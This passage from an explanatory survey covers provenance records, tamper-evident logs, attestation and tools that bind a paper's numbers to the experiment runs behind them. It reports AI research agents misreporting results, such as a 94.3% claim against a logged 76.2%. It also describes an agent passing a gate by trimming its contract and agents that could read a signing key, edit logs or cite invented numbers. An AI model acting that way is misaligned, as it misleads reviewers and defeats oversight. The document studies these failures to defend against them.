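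noWorkflow also records function calls with their arguments and return values. The user can then query which files may have influenced the chart, and she gets back the two rainfall files. If she changes the script and runs it again, noWorkflow stores a second trial and can display the differences. If she restores the first trial, noWorkflow saves her current script before replacing it. Many ordinary records fail because someone forgets to save a version, and here she doesn't have to remember.

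The record is still incomplete. By default, noWorkflow follows execution only in the main script, partly because long loops would produce enormous records. It doesn't capture network traffic or database access directly, only the function calls that request them. If R17 fetched its test set from a website, the record would show the request, but the same address might serve a different file a month later.

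ReproZip works one level lower, by tracing system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system (to open a file, for example). It does this with ptrace, according to *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey of such tools. Tracing system calls works for scripts in any programming language, and the trace would include the undeclared label file that Snakemake missed. ReproZip then packs the files so that someone else can run the experiment on another computer.

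ReproZip's introduction says users can review and edit the file list before creating the package, so the package isn't purely a record of what happened. An older edition of ReproZip's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the program can't trace an experiment across several machines, which would exclude many large training runs. *Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* (2020) also criticizes ReproZip because it copies software but doesn't, by default, record how it was built.

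A more basic difficulty is that a system-call trace can be hard to connect to the steps of the script, as Pimentel and colleagues note in their 2019 survey. The trace might show that R17 opened 900 files, most of them parts of libraries, and wrote four. A tool can work out which inputs influenced which outputs in two ways, but neither fully solves this version of the painter's problem. It can assume that everything a process read influenced everything it wrote, which produces false connections, such as one from R17's unused word list to its outputs. It can instead follow individual values through the program, which takes more computing and tends to miss some real connections.

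### Experiment trackers

Machine-learning researchers commonly use experiment trackers. A few lines added to the training script send settings and results to a database with a web page for comparing runs. MLflow is an open-source tracker that began at the software company Databricks, and Weights & Biases is a commercial service. People mostly adopt trackers to find out which run did best, so their value as evidence for outsiders is something of a side benefit.

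In MLflow, the record of R17 would contain roughly the following:

| Field | Entry for R17 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Run ID and name | a long random identifier, plus the name "R17" | MLflow makes the ID; the programmer can choose the name |
| Experiment | the group of runs that R17 belongs to | the programmer |
| User | the account that started the run | MLflow |
| Start and end times | to the millisecond | MLflow |
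| Status | finished (it could also be running, failed or killed) | MLflow |
| Source | the script's name and the latest saved code version | MLflow, if the script is in a Git repository |
| Parameters | seed = 17, passes over the data = 20 | a logging call |
| Metrics | accuracy = 0.872, with a time and step number | a logging call |
| Dataset | name, location and a short hash | a logging call |
| Artifacts | classifier, predictions, metrics file | a logging call |
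| Tags | "final model" | anyone with permission, during the run or later |

For some popular machine-learning libraries, one line of code makes MLflow log parameters and metrics automatically. Otherwise, MLflow stores what the script sends. This matters most for metrics, because those are the numbers papers report. MLflow will record 0.872 as "accuracy" whether the evaluator computed the value or the programmer typed it into the script. The name also doesn't show which data it was measured on. A metric can also have several values. If R17 logged its accuracy after each of 20 passes, the record holds 20 accuracies, and a paper might quote the highest instead of the last.

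Even the automatic fields need interpretation. If the computer loses power, the script can't report that it failed, so the run may stay marked as "running" indefinitely. The recorded code version is the last one committed (saved) in Git, the usual program for tracking changes to code, so it misses any later edits. Weights & Biases also saves uncommitted changes, but only to files that Git already tracks, so a new file can still be missing.

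DVC, short for Data Version Control, combines features of a tracker and a workflow system. The programmer declares steps much as in Snakemake, and DVC writes a hash of each step's inputs and outputs to a small text file that Git can store. A companion library logs metrics when the code calls it. Like Snakemake, DVC checks the inputs that the programmer listed. If somebody changes one label in a listed test set, its hash no longer matches the recorded one, and DVC reports that the step is out of date.

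Notebooks cause a different problem. A program such as Jupyter lets a researcher run blocks of code, called cells, in any order, and keeps variables in memory. Suppose she sets a decision threshold of 0.3 in one cell, evaluates the classifier in another, and then deletes the first cell. The threshold still affects the result, but it is no longer in the notebook. Someone who runs the notebook from the top in a new session will get an error or a different accuracy.

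The tools handle these cases quite differently:

| What goes wrong | Workflow system | Observation tool | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the metrics file after the run | may accept the edit as a new input | noWorkflow keeps the original copy but doesn't see the edit | keeps the original value if the script logged it |
| Someone runs code without committing it | can re-run a changed step, but may not keep the old script | noWorkflow keeps a copy of the script | MLflow names the last commit; Weights & Biases also saves changes to tracked files |
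| Outside data change | misses changes to inputs that nobody declared | noWorkflow copies local files but doesn't capture downloads directly | notices only if the programmer logs a hash and somebody compares it |
| A notebook depends on a deleted cell | usually avoids this by starting each step afresh | can record the cell if it was watching when the cell ran | records the result, and the threshold only if the code logs it |

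A laboratory can combine a workflow system with an experiment tracker, for example by running a Snakemake workflow whose training step logs to MLflow. If someone later edited the metrics file, a reader could detect the change by comparing the file with the original accuracy in MLflow.

### Packaging the record

A provenance record is much less useful if it stays in one laboratory's database. RO-Crate is a standard for packaging research files with a description that other software can read. The package is an ordinary folder containing a file called ro-crate-metadata.json, which lists the contents and their authors, licenses and relationships. An extension, Workflow Run RO-Crate, adds a run's history. It would describe R17 as an action with a start time, end time, inputs, outputs and the program that carried it out, which corresponds closely to PROV's activity and entities. *Human–AI Interactions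 as First-Class Data* (2026) lists Workflow Run RO-Crate among the formats that build on PROV, along with ProvONE, which adds terms for workflows.

A crate makes a record easier to exchange and archive but no more complete, because software can only pack what a person or program captured earlier.

### Recording what an agent did and why

When AI agents do research, a result's history includes decisions made by a model. If an agent chose R17's settings after misreading an earlier result, an ordinary provenance graph will contain the settings but not the misreading. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover these decisions. It treats an AI agent as a subtype of PROV's agent, and each tool use or language model call as an activity. A model call *used* a prompt and a particular model with its settings, and it generated a response. If a tool relied on that response,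 a *wasInformedBy* arrow joins the two activities.

The programmer captures all this by putting a one-line marker, called a decorator, above each tool's code and sending model calls through a wrapper. The wrapper saves the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

The researchers tried the system on an experimental workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several control choices and an analysis routine scores them. An agent then prompts OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to pick one for the next layer. Each decision feeds into the next, so a mistake on one layer could spoil much later ones. An engineer can use the graph to trace a bad layer back through the decisions, prompts and sensor readings that led to it. The evaluation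 was preliminary, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. The first version also recorded only the agent's name and identifier, although the provenance model has room for the version of its code and tools.

*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that the record should cover more than prompts, because the model steering an experiment may be a classifier or a surrogate (a fast approximation of a slower simulation), which may have no prompt to save. It recommends recording the model's state, the scientific input, the rule that turned the output into a decision, and the action that followed.

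PROV also can't express that a piece of evidence agrees with a sentence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, finds that *used*, *wasGeneratedBy* and *wasDerivedFrom* work unchanged for agents, but that agents need new relations for "supports" and "contradicts." For example, R17's metrics file supports "87.2% accuracy" and contradicts "89.2% accuracy." The history of the files is the same in both cases, so a program has to compare their contents to tell the difference. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) calls for records that link claims to evidence and also show which evaluator accepted or rejected a result and where a person intervened.

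A log that an agent writes about its own work is weak evidence of what it ran, because the agent can mistakenly record a test that never happened. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, includes the developers' instruction to a coding agent to write a new log for every session and never delete or summarize earlier ones. Each log had to cover the work finished, the decisions made and the reasons for them, and the files changed. These logs help the next session pick up the work, and they may be the only record of the agent's reasons.

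*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant in which software observes the agent and writes the log. Each tool call adds one line with the tool, its inputs, the time, the run, the model, and the files the call read and wrote, each with a hash. When a tool names the file it works on, as a file editor does, the software labels the link between the call and the file "observed." A command that starts a script is harder to trace because it may not name the files the script will open, and an agent runs most of its experiments this way.

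The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) saves its plans before the experiments that use them, along with every request to a language model and the response. It also lists each claim with its evidence and marks whether the claim is exploratory. It provides one program that regenerates the paper's numbers, tables and figures without calling an AI model, so a reviewer can compare the output with the manuscript.

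Few research agents come with records this complete. In their survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. They caution that these percentages are approximate.

They also identify a limit that better logging wouldn't remove. A tracker records only what it receives from the harness, the software that runs the agent and its experiments. A manual edit or a command run outside the harness doesn't appear in the graph, and an agent's stated reason for a decision may not be the real one. Even a complete log describes only the run. If MLflow holds 0.872 for R17 and the agent writes 89.2% in the abstract, MLflow won't raise an error, because it doesn't read the abstract. A person or a separate program has to compare the two numbers.

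## How can a log be protected against later changes?

Experiment trackers and workflow systems store their records in ordinary files and databases, so an administrator can change R17's accuracy about as easily as an author can change it in a spreadsheet. Access rules limit who can do this, but they don't help a reader find out whether anyone did. Cryptographic protection lets a checker detect changes to the log without trusting the person who kept it.

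### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, each new entry includes the hash of the previous one. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a system for recording the work of AI agents, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's research on time-stamping.

Suppose that R17 classified only 209 of the 250 test items correctly, an accuracy of 0.836. The hashes below are invented and have four characters, while real ones usually have 64.

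| Entry | Record | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R16 | accuracy 0.828 | 5e07 | a41c |
| R17 | accuracy 0.836 | a41c | 7b92 |
| R18 | accuracy 0.860 | 7b92 | d3f0 |

The program computes R17's hash, 7b92, by joining R17's record to R16's hash, a41c, and hashing the combined text. R18's hash covers 7b92, so it also depends indirectly on the records of R17 and R16.

Months later, somebody changes R17's accuracy to 0.872. A checker who recomputes the hash gets c815 instead of the stored 7b92. The editor can overwrite 7b92 with c815, but then R18 contains the wrong previous hash. Correcting R18 changes its own hash from d3f0 to 1e6a, so the editor has to correct every later entry as well.

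A computer can rehash thousands of short entries in under a second, so anyone who controls the whole log can quickly rebuild it from R17 onward, and the result will pass every internal check. To catch the edit, the checker needs an old hash that the editor couldn't change. Suppose a colleague received d3f0 by email on the day R18 finished. The rebuilt log has 1e6a in that position, so it can't be the log that existed that day. From the mismatch, she can tell only that the changed entry was R18 or an earlier one.

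The last entry in the chain needs particular care because no later entry contains its hash. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (Zhou and Yu, 2026) describes a writing workflow that seals its files in Git. A log with one altered byte in its last entry still passed both audits until the team added a checkpoint. Somebody could also delete R18, which would leave a shorter but valid chain.

### Lodging hashes with an outsider

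A trusted timestamp is a more formal version of the colleague's email. The laboratory sends the hash d3f0 to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. RFC 3161, an internet standard, defines the format. The authority receives only the hash, so the laboratory doesn't have to reveal any results.

The timestamp shows that the log up to R18 existed in this form by a certain time, but not when the runs took place. Someone could invent all three runs and then have the hash timestamped.

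A laboratory also has to decide how often to lodge a hash, because anyone in control of the log can still rewrite entries made since the last one. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a system that records an AI agent's actions and lodges a hash after every batch. On synthetic workloads, it added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action. Lodging the hashes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organization controls, cost only $2.30 per 100,000 actions in batches of 100.

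A blockchain is useful mainly when two parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party. If they have, a timestamping authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues. A journal could name such a service in its submission rules, so most research papers wouldn't need a blockchain.

### Merkle trees and public logs

A hash chain is awkward for proving a single entry. To check R17 against the last hash in a log of a million runs, a reader would have to process everything after R17. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The program hashes each run's record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. For four runs:

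| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Runs | h16, h17, h18, h19 |
| Pairs | A = hash(h16, h17), B = hash(h18, h19) |
| Root | hash(A, B) |

The laboratory deposits only the root. To prove later that R17 was in the log, it gives the checker R17's record, h16 and B. The checker hashes the record to get h17, combines it with h16 to get A, combines A with B, and compares the result with the deposited root. She never sees the records of the other three runs.

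The proof for four runs needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one. A proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At the usual 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up 640 bytes.

A second kind of proof shows that new entries were added to a log without changing the old ones. Suppose the log had four runs in March and has seven in April. The checker kept March's root, and the laboratory gives her one hash covering the three new runs. If the two combine to give April's root, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling give the general method in *RFC 9162*. It needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, where *n* is the number of entries in the newer log.

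Their document specifies Certificate Transparency, the best-known public use of these trees. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, but an issuer may give one to the wrong person. Public logs record the certificates so that website owners can check for entries they didn't expect. This makes a bad certificate hard to keep secret, though it doesn't prevent one from being issued. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. If the log's operator later can't prove that the certificate is in the tree, the timestamp is evidence that the operator has misbehaved. A research community could run a similar log for the roots of laboratories' experiment logs.

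The operator of a transparency log can still cheat by showing different people different trees, each internally consistent. Those people can detect this by comparing the signed roots they received. Laurie and colleagues do not specify in their standard how to make this comparison, and they conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

### Which changes a checker can detect

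| What somebody does to the log | Can a checker detect it? |
|---|---|
| Edits or deletes an entry after lodging a hash that covers it | yes |
| Edits an entry before lodging the next hash | no |
| Shows two versions to two people | yes, if they compare roots |
| Enters a false accuracy as soon as the run finishes | no |
| Never enters a run | no |

The last two rows matter most for research. If the evaluator computed 0.836 and the script sent 0.872 to the log, the hash chain will preserve 0.872. An author can also invent a result before logging it, and the invented result will then have a timestamp. But protecting the log forces her to invent it before she knows what a reviewer will ask for or what accuracy the older method will reach.

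Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder doesn't guarantee completeness. A jump in run numbers from R17 to R19 would suggest that R18 is missing, but an unrecorded run on someone's laptop leaves no gap in the numbering. Finding unrecorded runs requires outside evidence, such as a computing center's usage records.

### Separating the log writer from the experimenter

Logging systems often sign their entries. The signer uses a private key to produce a digital signature from the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry hasn't changed since. The signature identifies the signer only if nobody else has the private key.

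If the experimenter has the signing key, she can edit R17 and sign the new version, and the signature will be valid. This is a practical problem with research agents, which usually run commands on the same computer as their experiments. If the logging program runs under the agent's account, the agent can read the key, stop the program or send it made-up values. Even an agent with no intent to deceive may overwrite the log while trying to repair a failing script.

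Lodged hashes help protect only past log entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues, following earlier work by Schneier and Kelsey, assume that once an attacker controls the computer, nobody can rely on what it writes from then on. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the organization under audit runs its own append-only log, an outsider still has to trust that organization.

The remedy is to put the log writer outside the experimenter's control. In the R17 example, the evaluator would run on a separate service and send its result straight to the log. The experimenter's account could start the evaluation and read the entry, but couldn't change it. The private key would stay on the service, which someone outside the project would administer. The FDA's rules on computer-generated audit trails apply the same principle to people. Small teams may struggle to find a second person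 for this role. In Zhou and Yu's project, one seat both produced the work as operator and settled disputes about it as adjudicator, which they list as an unresolved conflict.

### Signed statements about how a file was made

A signed log entry shows that nobody has changed the record since the signing. An attestation goes further and describes how a result came about. Software developers use attestations to show which source code a downloadable program came from, and the same process would work for R17 on a university's computing cluster:

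1. The cluster fetches the code and the test set, and hashes both.
2. It runs the code and hashes the resulting metrics file.
3. It writes a statement that links the hash of the metrics file to the hashes of the code and test set, the settings, and the start and end times.
4. It signs the statement with a key that the experiment's code can't read.
5. A journal checks the signature with the cluster's public key, hashes its own copy of the metrics file and compares the result with the statement.

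The last step matters because a valid signature on its own could belong to a statement about some other file.

Several existing tools cover parts of this process. In-toto provides a format for signed statements about each step. Sigstore lets people sign with an existing online identity and records the signatures in a log (*Sentry*, 2025). *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) combines the two for model training. Its statements cover the data, the code, the software environment, the random seeds, the type of processor and a hash of the training log. In *Atlas* (2025), each step's statement also includes the hash of the statement for its input, so a reader can trace a model back to its training data.

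SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard it is to forge such a statement. At Level 1 of its *Build* requirements, the statement exists but is easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs it. At Level 3, the platform also prevents user-defined steps from reading the signing key. A researcher who logs results from her own script has roughly Level 1 protection. An agent that writes its own experiment code needs Level 3, because that code is a user-defined step and could otherwise read the key.

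These frameworks suit software builds better than agents because they are designed for a fixed sequence of steps. An agent may abandon an experiment, go back and try something else. *NovaFabric* therefore signs the record of a whole session as one unit, then adds a trusted timestamp and an entry in a Merkle tree.

### Attestation by hardware

A reader who accepts the cluster's signature has to trust its administrators. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, reduces the need for that trust by keeping the signing key inside the processor. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so an administrator can't read it.

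*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how an enclave produces an attestation. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before running it, and the chip signs the hashes. The checker supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed report, so no one can pass off an old report as new. She then compares the hashes with those of the software she expected. If the source code is public and always builds to identical files, she can compute the expected hashes herself.

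*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that if the code is secret, someone checking its hash can confirm only that code with that hash is running. The paper proposes running automated tests on the secret code inside another enclave, whose own software is public, and signing the result.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applied hardware attestation to AI evaluations. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the auditor's code on the model. The signed result links the score to hashes of the model, the code and the test data, and goes into a public log. If somebody later changed the score in the report, it would no longer match the logged result. The prototype tested a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

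It cost 2.2 times as much as the same work on an ordinary processor. Language models normally run on graphics processors (GPUs), which this enclave couldn't use, and by the prices in the paper it cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. (The paper's own figure of 21.7 matches the ordinary processor without the enclave.)

Newer GPUs have their own secure mode, and its overhead has fallen sharply. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a speed loss of about 1–3% for running language models on well-configured systems, and 10–13% for training on eight GPUs. Standard software lost 30–40% in some configurations. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they didn't measure the time needed for attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured it at about 1.2 seconds on an earlier GPU.

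Trask and colleagues have also tried the method with two organizations that both had confidential material. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered private safety prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium, inside an enclave, so neither Google nor the evaluators had to hand over their secrets. The team found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The evaluators also accepted that they couldn't inspect all of Google's code and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so the check still partly depended on the company under evaluation.

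Researchers have found attacks on secure chips, so a reader also has to trust the manufacturer and its security updates. Some of these attacks require physical access to the chip.

Even if the chip is secure, the signature covers only what the code did. A script that prints 0.872 without testing anything would receive a valid attestation, so somebody has to read the code. Imamura warns that a developer can also run many audits and disclose only the favorable ones, and suggests that whoever relies on the result specify the required audit in advance.

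### Mathematical proof of a computation

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The person who ran a model proves that the output follows from a particular set of weights, without revealing the weights. She first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that prevents her from swapping them later, and then turns the computation into equations that a checker can verify.

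Checking such a proof takes between milliseconds and a few seconds. Producing it is slow, because the equations have to account for every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one pass of a 2,048-token text through a model with 13 billion parameters takes almost 15 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps that finishes in a few minutes would need between one and a half and three days of proving. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. That would be far faster, but the claim comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

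*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves time by proving a test result instead of the training. The auditor chooses the test data after the developer has committed to the finished weights, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the data. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

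An approach that needs less computation is to check a random sample of the training steps. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the weights at every step in a signed hash chain, then replay some steps to see whether they give the recorded result. The more steps a developer falsifies, the more likely a replay is to catch one. The method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with 2 billion parameters. But in the fast version, the program that signs the chain runs on the developer's computer. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer can't extract or imitate it. If that assumption fails, the developer can sign a record of training that never happened.

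## How is each number in a manuscript bound to its run?

Even if a well-protected log keeps R17's accuracy intact, an author can still type the wrong value, such as 82.7%, into the abstract. One remedy is to have a program insert the number from the log. Another is for the author to attach a pointer to each number while writing, and for a program to follow the pointer and compare the written value with the logged one.

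### Documents that compute their own numbers

Statisticians have been inserting numbers by program for more than twenty years. Friedrich Leisch introduced Sweave in 2002 for R, a programming language for statistics. It lets an author keep the text of a paper and the code of its analysis in one source file. When she builds the paper, Sweave runs the code and puts the results into the tables and sentences. Yihui Xie's knitr, from 2012, made the method easier to use, and Quarto, from 2022, handles Python and Julia as well as R. In a Quarto source file, the sentence about R17 could look like this:

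```
Our classifier reaches `{python} f"{100 * accuracy:.1f}"`% accuracy.
```

Earlier in the file, a line of code reads the accuracy from R17's metrics file. The expression multiplies it by 100 and prints the result to one decimal place. If a corrected evaluator later counts 209 right answers instead of 218, the next build prints 83.6% in every sentence that uses the expression.

An author can still type the number instead of using the expression, and a typed 87.2 looks the same in the PDF as one the expression produced. Readers need the source file to tell them apart.

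Long experiments are another difficulty. An author can't retrain a classifier after every edit, so the document usually reads saved results. Knitr can store the output of a block of code and reuse it until the code changes, but by default it doesn't check whether a data file has changed. If the path in the code leads to R16's folder, the document will print R16's accuracy instead of R17's without any warning. A self-computing document therefore still needs a check that it read the file R17 wrote, for example by comparing the file's hash with the one in the log.

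Zhou and Yu combine the method with their sealed Git history. In their workflow, nobody types a reported number. A registered script assembles the manuscript from its sources, and a second program can repeat the build in a clean environment and compare the result with the stored manuscript byte by byte. They had not yet registered a version of the manuscript for this test when they collected their results, so they reported the outcome as undefined rather than as a perfect score. They also found that a script can keep inserting outdated text. One note in their results was hard-coded when their index of claims was empty, and the script kept printing it after the index had entries.

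### Clicking from a number to the code

An early research agent, data-to-paper, applied similar ideas to papers written by language models. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes how it takes a dataset with a description and guides ChatGPT models through 17 steps, from exploring the data to writing the paper. The models write the analysis code, but data-to-paper runs it. It also chooses which earlier results the models receive at each step, so it can work out where the numbers in the text came from.

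In the papers they call "data-chained," a reader can click on a number and follow it back:

1. The number leads to a note with the formula behind it and an explanation.
2. The values in the formula lead to the table they came from.
3. The table leads to the output file that the code produced.
4. The output file leads to the lines of code that wrote it.

The note helps with numbers that no table contains, such as the difference between two averages. In the journal version, Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony (2024) add that the platform can replay a run from its log files and produce the same manuscript. A new run on the same data gives a different paper because the model's answers vary.

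The team checked ten papers that the agent had written from two public datasets without human help. The tables matched the analysis output in all ten, but two papers had serious errors. In one, the conclusions went beyond a correct analysis. In the other, the analysis was wrong, and the paper reported unfounded associations between politicians' party and their interactions on Twitter.

The team also asked the agent to repeat a published study that compared several models for predicting how deep to place a child's breathing tube. The agent got this wrong in 90% of attempts, but in only 10–20% when the task involved fewer models. Links like these show a reader which lines of code to examine, but the reader still has to judge whether the analysis makes sense.

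### Tagging claims before writing the prose

ScientistOne, Google's research agent, starts binding numbers to their sources before it writes any paragraphs. In the first stage, Conceive, a language model reads the experiment log, the scores, the code and notes on earlier literature, then outlines the paper's argument. It tags every factual claim in the outline with a source, such as a log line, a reference or the result of an ablation (a run with one component removed to measure its contribution).

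Ground, the next stage, checks the tags with ordinary code instead of a language model. Every source must exist, and the paper's main score must match that of the best run. A score for an older method must trace back to the agent's literature notes or be labeled "estimated." Ground marks each claim as supported, partly supported or unsupported. If the share of supported claims stays below a set threshold, the system abandons the paper.

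Critic uses a language model to look for problems that are hard to catch with fixed rules, such as contradictions and unfair comparisons. In the Resolve stage, a model rewrites the outline to address the flags from Ground and Critic, and drops or softens unsupported claims. The system runs these three stages at most twice, and stops sooner if no flags remain or their number stops falling. Compose then writes the paper section by section from the checked outline.

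Writing can introduce mistakes, such as a badly rounded number or a finding credited to the wrong paper, so the Claim Verifier checks the draft again. It compares each number with its source, uses a language model to check whether a cited paper's abstract supports the sentence, and compares the wording of method descriptions with the log. The system then corrects or deletes claims that fail and removes the tags. Readers of the finished PDF therefore can't trace a number to its source, as they can in a data-to-paper manuscript, unless they also have the separate provenance records.

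Meng and colleagues measured the claim provenance rate, the share of numerical claims that match their sources. In 15 papers, the verifier found 639 numerical claims and matched 627 of them (98.1%) to logged values within a 5% tolerance. The team inspected the 12 failures and counted two to four real mismatches, which would put the rate at about 99%. The others were false alarms. For example, the verifier treated the "80" in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result and parsed the subscript *k* − 1 in a formula as the number −1.

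That correction removes false alarms, but the other 627 could still include false matches because the check allows a 5% margin. A logged accuracy of 87.2% would support any reported value from about 82.8% to 91.6%, so a mistyped 89.2% would pass. Ground's separate check on the main score gives some protection, but it doesn't cover most of the numbers in a paper.

### Why the pointer matters

Without pointers, a checker could search the whole log for each reported number. The illustrative calculation below shows how weak that test can be.

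Suppose a log holds 200 numbers scattered at random on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100, which covers four powers of ten. Each number is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 10 and 100. Somebody invents a number from the same range. It falls within 5% of one particular entry if it lies between 0.95 and 1.05 times that entry, and this band covers

log₁₀(1.05 / 0.95) / 4 ≈ 0.0435 / 4 ≈ 1.1%

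of the scale. The chance of missing all 200 bands is about (1 − 0.0109)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.11, so the invented number matches something in the log about 89% of the time. (If the entries were evenly spaced instead of random, their bands would overlap and every invented number would match.)

A stricter rule would require the logged value to round to exactly the reported one. For an invented 87.2, the same method gives:

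| Rule | Matches any of the 200 entries | Matches one named entry |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5% | about 89% | about 1.1% |
| Equal after rounding to one decimal place | about 2.5% | about 0.01% |

Real results bunch together, which makes strict rounding a weaker substitute for a pointer than it looks here. The 250-item test set allows only 21 scores from 82% to 90%. If forty runs landed on those scores at random, an invented accuracy chosen from the same 21 would match at least one run about 86% of the time. More decimal places wouldn't help, because two runs that each got 218 items right have exactly the same accuracy.

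A reported number can also be linked to the wrong run. Meng and colleagues found that a paper by another research agent reported a score of 25.39 from an ablation, although the submitted code had scored 22.79.

The 1.1% also depends on how precise the pointer is. ScientistOne's verifier accepts a match up to three lines above or below the tagged one. If each of those seven lines held one number, the chance of an accidental match would rise to about 7%. The verifier also tries converting between percentages and fractions, and between milliseconds and seconds, which raises the chance further.

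More importantly, the calculation assumes that the writer chose the log entry without looking for a convenient value. If an agent invents a number first and then searches the log for something to cite, the figure is 89% again. ScientistOne's design requires the agent to have the source before writing the sentence, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the same model proposes the claims and the tags.

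### Refusing a claim without a finished run

Some systems check whole tasks instead of sentences. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) requires an agent to write a contract before it runs a task. The contract names the run identifier, the metrics and files the run must produce, and the status it must reach. An approval gate rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD." Three AI agents must also approve the contract. After the run, a verification gate queries MLflow to check that the run exists, its status is "finished," and the promised files are there. It checks metrics only if the contract requires them.

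Chen compared three versions of the system on eight small machine-learning tasks, all with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Version | Tasks counted as unsupported claims | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | 8 of 8 | 24 minutes |
| Verification gate only | 2 of 8 | 28 minutes |
| Both gates | 0 of 8 (7 verified, 1 blocked before it ran) | 26 minutes |

The comparison is not clear-cut. In the version without gates, logging to MLflow was optional, so a missing record doesn't show that the agent skipped the work. In the version with only the verification gate, two tasks failed, and Chen says the gate blocked both claims after the runs had finished. Adding the approval gate therefore prevented wasted runs rather than catching false reports that the verification gate had missed. For one of those two tasks, the agent got past the approval gate by cutting its contract from eight metrics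 to the five that its code recorded. Chen's tables also disagree on whether the middle version verified five tasks or six.

Chen, the sole author, ran each version once and argues that this is enough because a run identifier either exists or doesn't. But an agent may log a file on one attempt and fail to log it on the next, so repeated trials would have been informative.

Even the optional metric check only compares the logged value with an allowed range, not with the number in the report. In one of Chen's examples, an agent reports 94.3% accuracy when its metrics file contains 76.2%. If the contract allowed any accuracy between 0 and 100%, this report would pass both gates. The gates establish that the claim is linked to a finished run, but a separate program would still have to compare the reported number with the logged one.

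### Binding the inputs

A reported number can match its log entry and still depend on a made-up input. In simulations of materials, for instance, the result depends on the energy cutoff, a setting that limits how much detail the calculation includes. Researchers normally choose the cutoff by raising it until the result stops changing, but an agent could skip this test and make up a plausible value.

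DREAMS, an agent that runs such simulations, has a rule against this. According to the University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, an undated web page about features still in development, a person first marks the settings that strongly affect the answer. To set one of them, the agent must cite an earlier result, and the software checks that the result exists and that its value equals the setting's. Only tool calls can create citable results. The agent must also give a reason for each setting and name the part of the study it belongs to.

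When the agent takes a number for the final report from a raw output file, it must use tools that require the relevant snippet of the file and check the value against it. This rule is meant to prevent mental arithmetic and casual rounding. A supervising agent also lists in advance which results the report must include, so that the agent writing the report can't leave out an inconvenient one unnoticed.

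An agent can still fool these checks by feeding an invented number into a calculator tool, which returns a result with a valid reference, or by citing a real result with the right value from an unrelated test. DREAMS therefore has another language model judge whether the source makes sense. The developers tested five models as judges on 62 legitimate cases and 83 fakes written to look convincing. Claude Fable 5 approved 3 fakes and flagged 1 legitimate case, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 1 fake and flagged 10 legitimate cases. The developers also used these cases to adjust the judge's instructions, so it may do worse on new kinds of fakes. In one run, judging took about 10% of all the text the models processed.

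### Numbers that no log contains

Many numbers in a paper aren't copies of a log entry. Suppose that run R12 tested the older method and got 208 of the 250 items right, and that R17 to R21 are five runs of the new classifier with different random seeds. Each kind of result needs a different binding:

| In the paper | What the binding must contain |
|---|---|
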